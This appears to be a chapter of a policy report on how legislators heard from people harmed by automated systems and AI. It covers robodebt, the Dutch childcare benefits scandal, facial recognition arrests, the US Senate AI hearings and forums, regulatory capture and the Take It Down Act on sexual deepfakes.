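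The government responded on September 28, 2017 (Services Australia's *Government response to the Community Affairs References Committee Report*) and refused to suspend the program (Computerworld's *Government rejects call to suspend Centrelink ‘robo-debt’ system*). It had already accepted all eight recommendations of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. These included clearer letters and more help by phone, but none ended averaging. The National Social Security Rights Network, an advocacy group, had told the senators that the system would be fundamentally flawed even if the department carried out all eight.

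The committee could do little about the refusal. Its chair, Rachel Siewert, belonged to the Greens, who were not in government, and it had no bill to amend because robodebt was a way of administering existing law. Averaging remained the main basis for debts until November 2019. That month, according to the Australian Senate's history of the inquiries, the Federal Court found that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. A second inquiry by the same committee ended in May 2022 with a single recommendation, a Royal Commission, which is an independent public inquiry with legal powers to demand documents and testimony. A new government set one up that August.

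The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). Some were mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). The commission's July 2023 report made two recommendations about automated decisions in general, not just in welfare (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). The first was that the government should consider a consistent legal framework for these decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. The second was that it should consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit the systems.

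In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only "in principle". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) sets out its promise to develop the legal framework. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that it committed only to "considering" an auditing body.

In the same document, two ministers thanked the people who had shared their stories but said the scheme ended because the Federal Court found it unlawful. Their party had been in opposition, so they had a motive to say that their predecessors had ignored the victims. Still, the Senate's history gives the same order of events. The government had rejected the senators' advice in 2017 and dropped averaging only in the month of a court ruling, so it was probably responding to the court.

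### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents money towards childcare in advance and can demand it back later. From 2013 it used a risk model, a program that scored each application for how likely it was to be wrong. Not having Dutch nationality raised a parent's score. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores but didn't know why a particular family had scored highly.

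The model selected people for checks, but a legal rule made the results ruinous. For years the tax office, with the courts' approval, treated the benefit as all or nothing. If a mother received €12,000 for a year's childcare and couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of her own share, the office could demand the whole €12,000 back. She would have faced the same bill if a perfectly fair model had selected her.

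Tens of thousands of parents were affected. Jaap Uijlenbroek, who ran the tax administration from 2017 to 2020, dated many of their problems to 2010–2015, before the model was in use. His written statement to parliament, *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* (2020), acknowledges that demands sometimes ran to tens of thousands of euros and drove families into poverty.

Dutch parents waited much longer than Michael for a parliamentary investigation. Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament pursued the case for years before the lower house set up a questioning committee on July 2, 2020. *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020), the chair's speech presenting the committee's report, lists the eight members, each from a different political group. One of them, Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party, had been among the parents' main allies in parliament.

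The committee used its public sessions in November 2020 to question, under oath, people who had run or overseen the system. Uijlenbroek was due on November 20, and Eric Wiebes, a former junior finance minister, appeared three days later (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor van dhr. Wiebes*, 2020). Parents appear to have spoken to the committee only in private. There is a good argument for this, since parents can describe the demand for money but usually can't explain who approved the policy or knew it was going wrong. But it left officials to describe the harm in public, and the parents' influence is harder to trace because there is no public transcript of what they asked for.

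The committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented injustice"), on December 17, less than six months after it began. Five days later two junior ministers wrote to parliament that many of the parents had never stood a chance, and that the committee blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax office (*Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020). A hearing about a faulty program would probably have missed the legislature's role, because the members holding it belonged to the institution that had written the harsh law.

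The Dutch government sent its formal reply to the committee on January 15, 2021 and resigned the same day. The accompanying note, Eerste Kamer's *Toelichting Catshuisregeling Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021), describes the compensation plan, under which each affected parent would get €30,000. Committees rarely bring down a government, but an election was already due in March, so the ministers gave up less by resigning than it might seem.

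The parents' case also led to a full parliamentary inquiry, Parliament's strongest investigative power, into the government's broader fraud policy. The committee warned in February 2024 that people could still suffer the same kind of injustice. The payments and the resignation addressed past harm but did not limit which risk models agencies could use next.

### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

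Facial recognition software compares a picture of a face with a collection of photos and picks out the closest matches. It can pick out the wrong person if the person pictured isn't in the collection or if the picture is poor.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home while his family watched. Someone had stolen watches from a shop, and the police had sent a blurry image from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police. The state's software matched it to an old driver's license photo of Williams, who hadn't been in the shop for years. The police held him for nearly 30 hours.

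Nobody knows how many people have been wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. In *Testimony of Robert Williams* (2021), Williams said there were at least two others, both Black men, and probably many more, because police and prosecutors often don't disclose that they used the software. Williams found out only because an officer, after seeing him hold the suspect's photo next to his own face, remarked that "the computer must have gotten it wrong". Robodebt victims, by contrast, received letters stating how much they supposedly owed.

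Williams testified to the House Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee on July 13, 2021, 18 months after the arrest. By then the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was helping him sue the police. He asked Congress to pass the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and made it harder for state and local police to pay for it.

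Williams told members that federal studies had found facial recognition software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times more often than white people, but that greater accuracy would not solve the problem. He didn't want his daughters' faces in a government database, or police at their door because a camera had recorded them at a protest. Victims often help legislators most by showing them a fault that needs fixing, but Williams asked them to ban a system that he thought would be dangerous even when it worked.

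Among the other witnesses, Barry Friedman of the Policing Project, a center that works on police accountability, wanted detailed regulation (Policing Project, *Testimony of Barry Friedman To the U.S. House of Representatives*, 2021). The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, testified that 14 of 42 agencies had used the technology in criminal investigations, and that only one had a way to track which outside systems its employees used. Some agencies had run searches after the attack on the Capitol that January.

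According to *Facial recognition is doing harm right now* (2021), by the campaign group Fight for the Future, members of both parties expressed serious concern, but the group questioned whether they would act. The group had backed the moratorium and so had a reason to press them, but its doubts proved correct, as Congress passed no general law on police use of the technology. In September 2022, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Facial recognition technology victimizes people of color. It must be regulated*, was still retelling Williams's testimony to argue for such a law.

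Disagreement over the remedy probably made a law less likely, since a member troubled by the arrest could support a ban, support regulation or wait for more facts. Federal agencies also found the technology useful, and the Capitol attack gave Democrats, who might otherwise have been the most skeptical of it, a reason to value it. Most police answer to cities and states, so Congress would have had to work largely through conditions on funding. There were also few known victims, and a member could easily have had no constituent who had complained.

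Some cities and states did act, but most of the best-known early laws can't be credited to this hearing. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, before the police arrested Williams. Massachusetts restricted police use of facial recognition searches in December 2020, seven months before he testified. Newspapers had reported his arrest that June, so his story may still have influenced the Massachusetts law.

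Massachusetts also set up a commission to study facial recognition further. On July 30, 2021, it heard from experts from Clearview AI, which sells the technology to police. Julie Bernstein, a member of the public who listened to the session, disputed the company's evidence in *Supplementary Written Evidence for the Commission on Facial Recognition* (2021). She said it conflicted with researchers' findings about women, people of color and poor-quality images.

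In June 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit and agreed that its police would not arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone. The settlement binds one police department, far less than the national moratorium he had asked Congress for. But his lawyers could negotiate the settlement's wording directly with the city, which a congressional witness cannot do with a bill.

### Why compensation came more easily than rules

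How soon legislators heard from victims depended largely on whether the victims could tell what had happened to them. Many Australians got letters at the same time, with figures they could check against their own payslips, and the first of them spoke at a hearing in April 2017, about five months after the mass mailing began. Dutch parents got their demands over several years, with no explanation of why the tax office had chosen them, and the public sessions came at least five years after many of their troubles. Williams learned what had happened to him only through an officer's careless remark.

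Hearing victims early did little good in Australia, however. According to the government's 2023 response, there were 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 after, so about four in five came after the press exposed the scheme. Nearly 250,000 were in a phase that started in October 2018, 16 months after the senators asked for a pause. The Dutch committee started much later but got results within weeks. By then the tax office had largely admitted the injustice, and the ministers needed the support of parties that had signed the committee's report.

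On September 7, 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, introduced a bill to create the framework for automated decisions that the Robodebt Royal Commission had suggested three years earlier. It would require human oversight of high-risk decisions and give people a right to a quick review, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that it would also carry out the commission's recommendation for an auditing body. The parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists no stage after its introduction.

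Three days later the government introduced a bill to exempt robodebt victims' compensation from tax and benefit income tests. About 125,000 people stood to gain (AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), and the bill passed both houses by September 17 (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Comparing it with a private member's bill isn't quite fair, because those seldom pass anywhere and the compensation came from a class action that the parties had already settled. But the government had also promised a framework of its own. It held a consultation, which drew 20 short survey responses and just over 40 submissions (Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*), but it didn't give the Attorney-General the job of leading the work until July 2026 (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

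Compensation is politically easier than a rule on automated decisions because it goes to a known group for something that has ended, and a new government can blame the old one for the cost. A rule would bind ministers still in office, across every department, including those that expect software to save them money. Robodebt began with a forecast saving of $1.7 billion over five years. No company had to lobby against the framework, because the government that would have had to obey it also largely controlled parliament's timetable.

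A law on automation can also fail if its wording is too narrow. Australia's Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990 set binding conditions on comparing tax and welfare records, but only when agencies matched people by their tax file numbers. For robodebt, the department matched them by other details, so the Act didn't apply and the department could look back six years instead of the four the Act allowed. In 2017 the senators recommended that the department follow the Act whichever method it used. Few victims could have asked for that change themselves, because a debt letter doesn't show how the agency matched the records.

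By 2026 older Australians were complaining about another program. Chaney says that for most of a year an algorithm decided their aged care funding and staff could not override a wrong decision. The government gave way after a revolt in the Senate, but Chaney says the change covers only results that are "clearly incorrect", and only in aged care.

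## The first US hearings on generative AI, 2023–2024

Congress took up generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) much sooner than legislators had taken up the automated decisions that harmed welfare claimants, Dutch parents and Robert Williams. The best-known early hearing was on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people could yet say that such a system had harmed them, and senators heard mostly from people who built or studied AI.

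### The Altman hearing

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was the chair, and Josh Hawley was the ranking member. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticizes the industry's claims.

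Altman said his worst fear was that AI developers would "cause significant harm to the world", and he asked Congress for rules. He suggested that a new agency license the most powerful models, with smaller companies and open-source projects exempt. Montgomery preferred "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

Companies rarely ask to be licensed, and critics suspected that Altman wanted a license requirement to keep competitors out. Hawley and Blumenthal's next proposals only partly suited OpenAI. In June 2023 they introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have stopped AI companies from using as a defense a 1996 law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. In September they published a framework for a broader law that included licenses for advanced models. Neither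 proposal became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Who testified about AI oversight

The hearing was the first of six that the subcommittee called "Oversight of AI". The other five ran until September 2024 and covered principles for regulation, possible legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies all six. The recordings total 15 hours and include testimony from 21 people, whom the paper's appendix sorts by affiliation.

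| Affiliation | Witnesses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 | Sam Altman, OpenAI |
| Research and technology industry | 3 | Gary Marcus, New York University |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 | William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI |
| News media companies and associations | 3 | Roger Lynch, Condé Nast |
| Academia only | 3 | Woodrow Hartzog, Boston University |
| Academia, formerly civil society | 1 | David Evan Harris, UC Berkeley |
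| State government | 1 | David Scanlan, New Hampshire |

In the main text, Leach writes that industry representatives were "ten of sixteen participants", which doesn't match the appendix. Eight of the 21 witnesses (38 percent) worked only in the technology industry. Adding the three researchers with industry ties makes 11 (52 percent), and adding the two former insiders makes 13 (62 percent). The figure in the text may come from a draft that left out the sixth hearing, since the first five had 17 witnesses, ten of whom either worked only in the industry or were researchers with industry ties.

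No witness on the list testified as a person harmed by AI. Publishers complained that AI companies had used their articles, but their witnesses spoke for businesses. Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, spoke as an official, though voters in his state had received robocalls with a clone of President Biden's voice.

Witnesses with ties to the industry don't necessarily take its side. The 11 with current ties include Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a public letter asking companies to pause training the most powerful models. Another is the head of Reality Defender, which sells software that detects deepfakes and might gain from strict rules on them.

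### Three ideas that senators repeated

Leach wanted to know what the witnesses taught senators to believe about AI. Leach sorted the witnesses, marked passages of testimony, most about three lines long, and grouped the passages into themes. The method draws heavily on Langdon Winner's 1980 essay about a mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. The machine eliminated an estimated 32,000 farm jobs. When an organization representing farmworkers sued university officials for spending public money on it, many people saw the workers as enemies of progress and gave their losses little thought.

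One theme was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't do this yet. At the next hearing, two months later, Blumenthal listed "curing cancer" among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. UC Berkeley professor Stuart Russell gave the largest estimate, valuing human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. He had nevertheless signed the same letter as Bengio calling for a pause.

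Senators also accepted that nobody could stop AI. William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said the "genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey used the same image. Blumenthal told a panel including Russell and Bengio that a pause wasn't going to happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush.

The remaining theme was rivalry with China. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, contrasted America's market-driven approach with China's state-driven one and warned senators against copying Chinese rules. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware worried that Chinese systems would reinforce the Communist Party's values and wanted AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

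Leach argues that senators took these ideas from the industry, but the order of the quotations supports this only for the ideas about benefits. Booker mentioned the genie in May 2023, four months before Dally did. Coons also raised Chinese values at the May hearing, 11 months before Gupta testified. Both senators may have picked up the ideas from earlier lobbying or the news, or already believed them.

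The study is also limited because Leach coded the testimony alone, with no second reader to check the themes, and gives examples without counting how often each idea came up or how often a senator rejected it. Leach also started from theories about how powerful groups shape what others believe, which makes it easier to notice senators agreeing with companies than arguing with them. For instance, Leach says Blumenthal was unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI or limit the companies' power, but the framework Blumenthal published with Hawley included licensing.

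Leach also treats much of the talk about benefits as hype and says AI models only copy patterns. These claims are less convincing now that the systems are far more capable than they were in 2023, but the main criticism of the hearings doesn't depend on them. Even if AI cures cancer, a committee still has to decide who should pay when a chatbot or a cloned voice injures someone, and nobody at these six hearings could describe such an injury from experience.

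### The closed AI Insight Forums

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer thought that ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. In the fall of 2023, he and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine private meetings called the AI Insight Forums. A schedule that Axios obtained (*Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum*, 2023) described them as a "dialogue between experts", which left little room for people whose only qualification was having been harmed.

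The guests at the first forum, on September 13, included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer to host Musk, Zuckerberg and other tech CEOs*. A few critics also came, such as Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, according to the list that CDIA's *Topics and Issues* compiled from news accounts. More than 65 senators attended, but only the four hosts could ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent".

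The public record consists mainly of guest lists, written statements and what participants told reporters. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published by Tech Policy Press, collects these. About 60 percent of the guests at the first forum were well-known figures from technology companies. The balance improved later, and of the 108 people who attended the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 from academia.

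Industry's share was therefore about 41 percent. Corporations and trade associations supplied 15 percent of congressional witnesses from 1960 to 2018 in Ban and colleagues' count, or about 28 percent excluding government and congressional witnesses. The categories don't match exactly, but business seems to have been better represented at the forums than at ordinary hearings.

The lists for the other eight forums give guests' jobs and identify none as a person harmed by AI. Advocates spoke for such people. Five of the 15 guests at the workforce forum were union leaders, including Bonnie Castillo, a registered nurse who leads National Nurses United. At the elections forum, the civil rights lawyer Damon Hewitt described robocalls that had threatened Black voters in 2020 and warned that AI could clone a trusted person's voice for the next campaign.

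Guests at the fourth forum, on "high impact" AI, discussed facial recognition at length. The 16 guests, who had two hours between them, included Hoan Ton-That, the head of Clearview AI, but nobody whom police had arrested after a false match. Robert Williams had told a House subcommittee about such an arrest two years earlier. According to Miller, several people in the room said Ton-That got a notable amount of time to speak. Ton-That said his company's software had helped to find child predators, and a labor leader replied that others had used facial recognition to watch workers and unmask protesters.

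Schumer promised legislation within months, but in May 2024 the four hosts instead published a 31-page "roadmap" for the Senate's committees, described in Miller, Lennett and Hendrix's *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (2024). It called for $32 billion in funding, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Working Group's AI Policy Roadmap Calls for $32B Funding Boost*. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) found that some companies, including IBM, praised the roadmap, while most other reactions were negative.

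Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, noted with approval that many of the 80-odd recommendations matched ones the Chamber had long supported. The overlap doesn't show that the Chamber caused them, since Richards's first example, funding for a national AI research resource, would also help universities. The forums weren't public, so outsiders can't easily tell which guests persuaded the hosts.

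### Two harmed witnesses in 2023

Two other Judiciary subcommittees did hear from people who said AI had harmed them. On June 13, 2023, the human rights subcommittee heard Jennifer DeStefano of Scottsdale, Arizona, whom the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) lists as a victim of an AI kidnapping and extortion scam. DeStefano had answered a call from an unknown number while her 15-year-old daughter, Brianna, was away at a ski race. According to Courthouse News, she heard a voice exactly like Brianna's and believed that someone was holding the girl for ransom. The caller had apparently cloned Brianna's voice.

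Jon Ossoff of Georgia, the subcommittee's chair, invited DeStefano to testify after a local television station's April report on her story went viral, according to the station's later report, *Scottsdale mom testifies about ‘terrorizing’ AI scam*. Stories that reach a committee through the press tend to be unusually frightening. Gizmodo reported that DeStefano also described a more ordinary case. Her mother had received a call asking for money for a hospital bill, in what sounded like the voice of DeStefano's uncle or another relative.

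At the hearing, Ossoff and the policy experts on the panel called for a federal privacy law, according to MeriTalk. Such a law might limit the recordings that companies collect, but it would hardly deter a caller who is already committing extortion and can copy a voice from a public video. Privacy advocates had wanted the law long before DeStefano testified, and a House committee had approved a version by a wide margin in 2022. No later bill can be clearly traced to her testimony.

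Her audience was also small. Crowell & Moring's *US Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* names three senators who took part, compared with more than 65 at Schumer's first forum.

Karla Ortiz, an artist who had helped design the look of Marvel's Doctor Strange, testified to the intellectual property subcommittee on July 12, 2023. She said AI companies had trained their models on almost all of her work without asking, and had let users type in her name to get pictures in her style. In *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023), she called artificial intelligence a "misleading term" because the systems depend on human work. She asked Congress to require consent, credit, compensation and transparency.

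No one defended the scammer DeStefano described, but Ortiz testified alongside a company she was suing, Stability AI. Its head of public policy, Ben Brooks, argued that training on existing pictures was legal "fair use", a copyright rule that allows some copying without permission. Matthew Sag, a law professor, agreed that it usually was. Ortiz's claim that the training was illegal was an allegation in a lawsuit. IPWatchdog's *Senate IP Subcommittee Mulls Federal Right of Publicity at AI and Copyright* (2023) reported that most senators there seemed to sympathize with the artists.

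*Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, shows that Coons, the chair, raised the idea of a federal right of publicity before anyone testified. This right would let people control the use of their voice and likeness. Universal Music's lawyer asked for it, and Adobe's lawyer asked for a similar right against impersonation. In October, Coons and three other senators who had attended released a draft of the NO FAKES Act, which covered digital copies of performers.

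That draft met the record company's requests more fully than the artist's, because a ban on copying someone's voice or face doesn't require companies to pay for training data. The closest match to Ortiz's request for transparency was the TRAIN Act, which Peter Welch introduced in November 2024 to help copyright owners find out whether a company had used their work to train AI. Welch was a member of the subcommittee, but the transcript doesn't list him as present. The bill got no vote before that Congress ended. Ortiz's request may have fared worse because companies such as Stability AI depended on free training data, while large companies on the same panel supported a right against impersonation.

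### How capture works

Critics of Altman's license proposal had in mind the oldest theory of capture, in which established companies seek strict rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. These experts worried more about weak rules, or none, and only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors.

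Whether a policy goes against the public interest, as capture requires, is hard to judge. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most didn't think companies had already captured US policy, though many were concerned about how much influence companies had. The interviewees named these channels most often:

| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
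| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby through meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence researchers through funding and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose which facts to disclose |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to prestigious executives and engineers |
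| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the coverage that officials see |

Agenda-setting can exclude people harmed by AI before anyone discusses a bill. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the focus on generated text and images allowed police and military uses to be ignored. A former congressional staffer described companies shifting arguments to technical details, which they know better than anyone else. A parent or artist harmed by AI can contribute little when the argument is about computing thresholds.

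Supplying expertise has a similar effect when the government has few experts of its own. Companies know what went into their models and can withhold that information. Interviewees cited GPT-4, about which OpenAI had disclosed less than it had about earlier models.

Advocacy depends partly on the number of lobbyists, and industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. Companies can also support regulation more enthusiastically in public than in private meetings.

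The revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry, gives companies people who know the lawmakers and may make current government staff reluctant to offend a future employer. A top aide to Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the first Insight Forum. That may be a coincidence, because Schumer would probably have invited Microsoft's chief executive anyway. The interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in AI policy.

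Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts important in these interviews, which describe early 2024. Money has become more prominent since. Birhane, Angius and colleagues report in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Mark Zuckerberg have backed tens of millions of dollars in political spending to promote industry-friendly policies.

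Birhane and colleagues sorted ways of influencing regulation into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. The last of these resembles the rivalry theme in the Senate hearings. The count reflects what reporters wrote about, and Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure how much capture occurs.

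Testimony about harm can make regulatory capture easier by hurrying lawmakers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may expose it to capture, particularly in fast-moving industries that know far more than their regulators. After a frightening hearing, lawmakers in a hurry may find that only a company's lawyers have a finished draft bill.

### Telling expertise from capture

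The companies' best reply is that legislators can't write workable rules without them. At Ortiz's hearing, Brooks explained that Stability AI had filtered a set of five billion images and trained its model on two billion of them. A senator writing a rule on consent needs to know this, and the company was the obvious source. Wei and colleagues agree that industry participation is often useful. The former staffer they interviewed recalled a cryptocurrency company sending former government cybercrime officials to a hearing. The officials mixed helpful information with points that suited the company.

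One way to test a company's claim is to see whether a competitor's conduct contradicts it. Brooks doubted that recent AI would have been possible without fair use, but Adobe's witness said his company had trained its image generator only on licensed, openly licensed and out-of-copyright pictures. This shows that Brooks's claim was too broad for image generators, though it doesn't prove that every kind of model could do without unlicensed work.

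Former employees can also check companies' claims if they are free to speak, and they had the chance to do so at the subcommittee's sixth hearing.

Another warning sign is when people's beliefs match their financial interests. At the eighth Insight Forum, Schumer asked guests for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. They could still have been right, since people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it, but the senators had good reason to ask them for evidence.

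In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 written comments sent to federal agencies about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical evidence.

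This evidence doesn't cover private meetings, and a company may leave its most useful knowledge unpublished. It also provides little information about people harmed by AI. Tran and colleagues left out very short comments, reasoning that they seldom contain much substance. Individuals had sent 8,327 of the 10,452 comments excluded at that stage.

The most direct evidence would be a record of what a company told lawmakers, what it asked for and what the final text said. Suppose the bus driver's bank tells the committee that it can't telephone every customer before freezing an account, because thieves could empty some accounts during the call. An independent auditor checks the bank's records and finds this risk in one freeze in twenty. Exempting those cases would make use of the bank's expertise, but dropping the telephone rule altogether at the bank's request would give the bank far more than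 its evidence justified.

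## Victims of sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act, 2023–2026

An intimate deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. In 2024 two teenage girls and their mothers testified to Congress after classmates made such images of the girls. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them. The bill already had its main provisions before either girl testified, but no other federal AI law has followed so clearly from the testimony of harmed people.

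### Who testified, and who invited them

Elliston Berry of Aledo, Texas, and Francesca Mani of Westfield, New Jersey, were both 14 in October 2023, when boys at their schools used AI to make nude images of them and their friends. The New Jersey case came up in Congress first, at a November 8 hearing on deepfakes where its victims did not testify. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican who chaired a House Oversight subcommittee, described the case there, according to Townhall (2023), a conservative news site. The victims and relatives testified at three later hearings.

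| Date | Committee | Who arranged it | Victims and relatives who testified |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 12, 2024 | House Oversight subcommittee | Nancy Mace, chair | Dorota Mani, Francesca's mother |
| June 26, 2024 | Senate Commerce, in Dallas | Ted Cruz, ranking member | Elliston Berry; her mother, Anna McAdams; Francesca Mani; Hollie Toups |
| November 19, 2024 | Senate Commerce subcommittee | John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn | Dorota Mani |

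The first two invitations came from Republicans: Mace, who was in the majority, and Cruz, a Texas senator who was in the minority. House Oversight Committee's *Mace Announces Second Hearing on Deepfakes* (2024) lists Dorota Mani among Mace's witnesses, and the Democrats added a law professor, Ari Waldman. Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Blackburn, a Republican, hosted the November hearing together, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). That hearing was about fraud and scams, and Mani was the only victim's relative among the four witnesses in Nimitz Tech's *Hearing 11-19-24* (2024).

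In March, Mani spoke mostly about her daughter's school. She said staff had read the girls' names over the intercom and suspended one boy for one day, and that the school's harassment policy still mentioned pagers and Walkmans but not AI. Asked about the psychological damage to teenagers, she replied that "we are not the majority", because few girls were in a position to take a stand as her daughter had (House Oversight Committee, *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes*, 2024). The family had lawyers who drafted a new policy for the school board.

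The Dallas hearing was unusually one-sided. Cruz was the only senator there, and nobody testified for a platform or a civil liberties group. When he asked the six witnesses whether his bill would make a real difference, all of them said it would. By Diermeier and Feddersen's reasoning, the rest of the chamber learns less from a hearing without an opponent.

The witnesses still had useful information, much of it about Snapchat. McAdams said the sheriff had served a warrant on the company and she had filled in its online forms, but the images of her daughter stayed up for eight and a half months. Then she met Cruz in his office, and his staff contacted the company. Cruz said the pictures were gone within an hour, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing transcript, *Take It Down* (2025). This was good evidence that Snapchat could have removed them at any time.

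Toups's case was different because the images of her, a Texan, were real and more than a decade old. The website that posted them offered to remove them for a fee. Police had no law to use, and a lawyer told her that Section 230, the legal shield for online services, protected the site. Her case helped show that the problem was older than AI and that a law limited to deepfakes would miss many victims.

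### What the law requires

The Act creates a crime for individuals and a duty for platforms. The crime is knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether real or AI-made. A fake counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and the crime doesn't cover matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for deepfakes of minors, according to A&E (2026). Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

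Platforms' duty to remove images began on May 19, 2026, a year after the signing. It applies to websites and apps that mainly host users' material. When a victim sends a valid request, the platform must remove the image and any duplicates within 48 hours, as Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can seek $53,088 for each violation.

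The Take It Down Act exempts broadband and email providers but not nonprofits, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026), a law firm's guide. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks messaging and gaming platforms are probably covered, but says it is unclear how broadly the FTC will read the word "service".

If a platform ignores a victim's takedown request, the victim can complain to the FTC but can't sue the platform under the Act, which has no private right of action. However, the Act does not preempt similar state takedown laws, so companies remain subject to them, according to the National Law Review.

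### What the witnesses asked for

Cruz unveiled the bill at a news conference on June 18, 2024, which is pictured in ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. Eight days later, he described the bill's contents in Dallas. With his description, we can compare the witnesses' requests with the bill as it stood before they testified and with the law that passed.

| Request | Who made it | In the bill Cruz described | In the law |
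|---|---|---|---|
| Fast removal by platforms | McAdams, Berry, Toups and others | Yes | Yes |
| A crime of publishing intimate images, real or fake | Most Dallas witnesses | Yes | Yes |
| A crime of threatening to publish them | Toups | Yes | Yes |
| A crime of making intimate deepfakes | Francesca Mani, Stefan Turkheimer | No | No |
| School policies on AI | Both Manis, McAdams | No | No |
| Joint action by web hosts and payment companies | Dorota Mani | No | No |

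The Take It Down Act kept the provisions that witnesses praised in the bill but didn't add the others they wanted. Turkheimer, of the anti-sexual-violence group RAINN, asked Congress to outlaw creating sexual deepfakes as well as sharing them. Britain made creating them a crime in a 2025 law, but in the United States, a boy who makes a nude image of a classmate doesn't violate the Act if he never posts it or threatens to.

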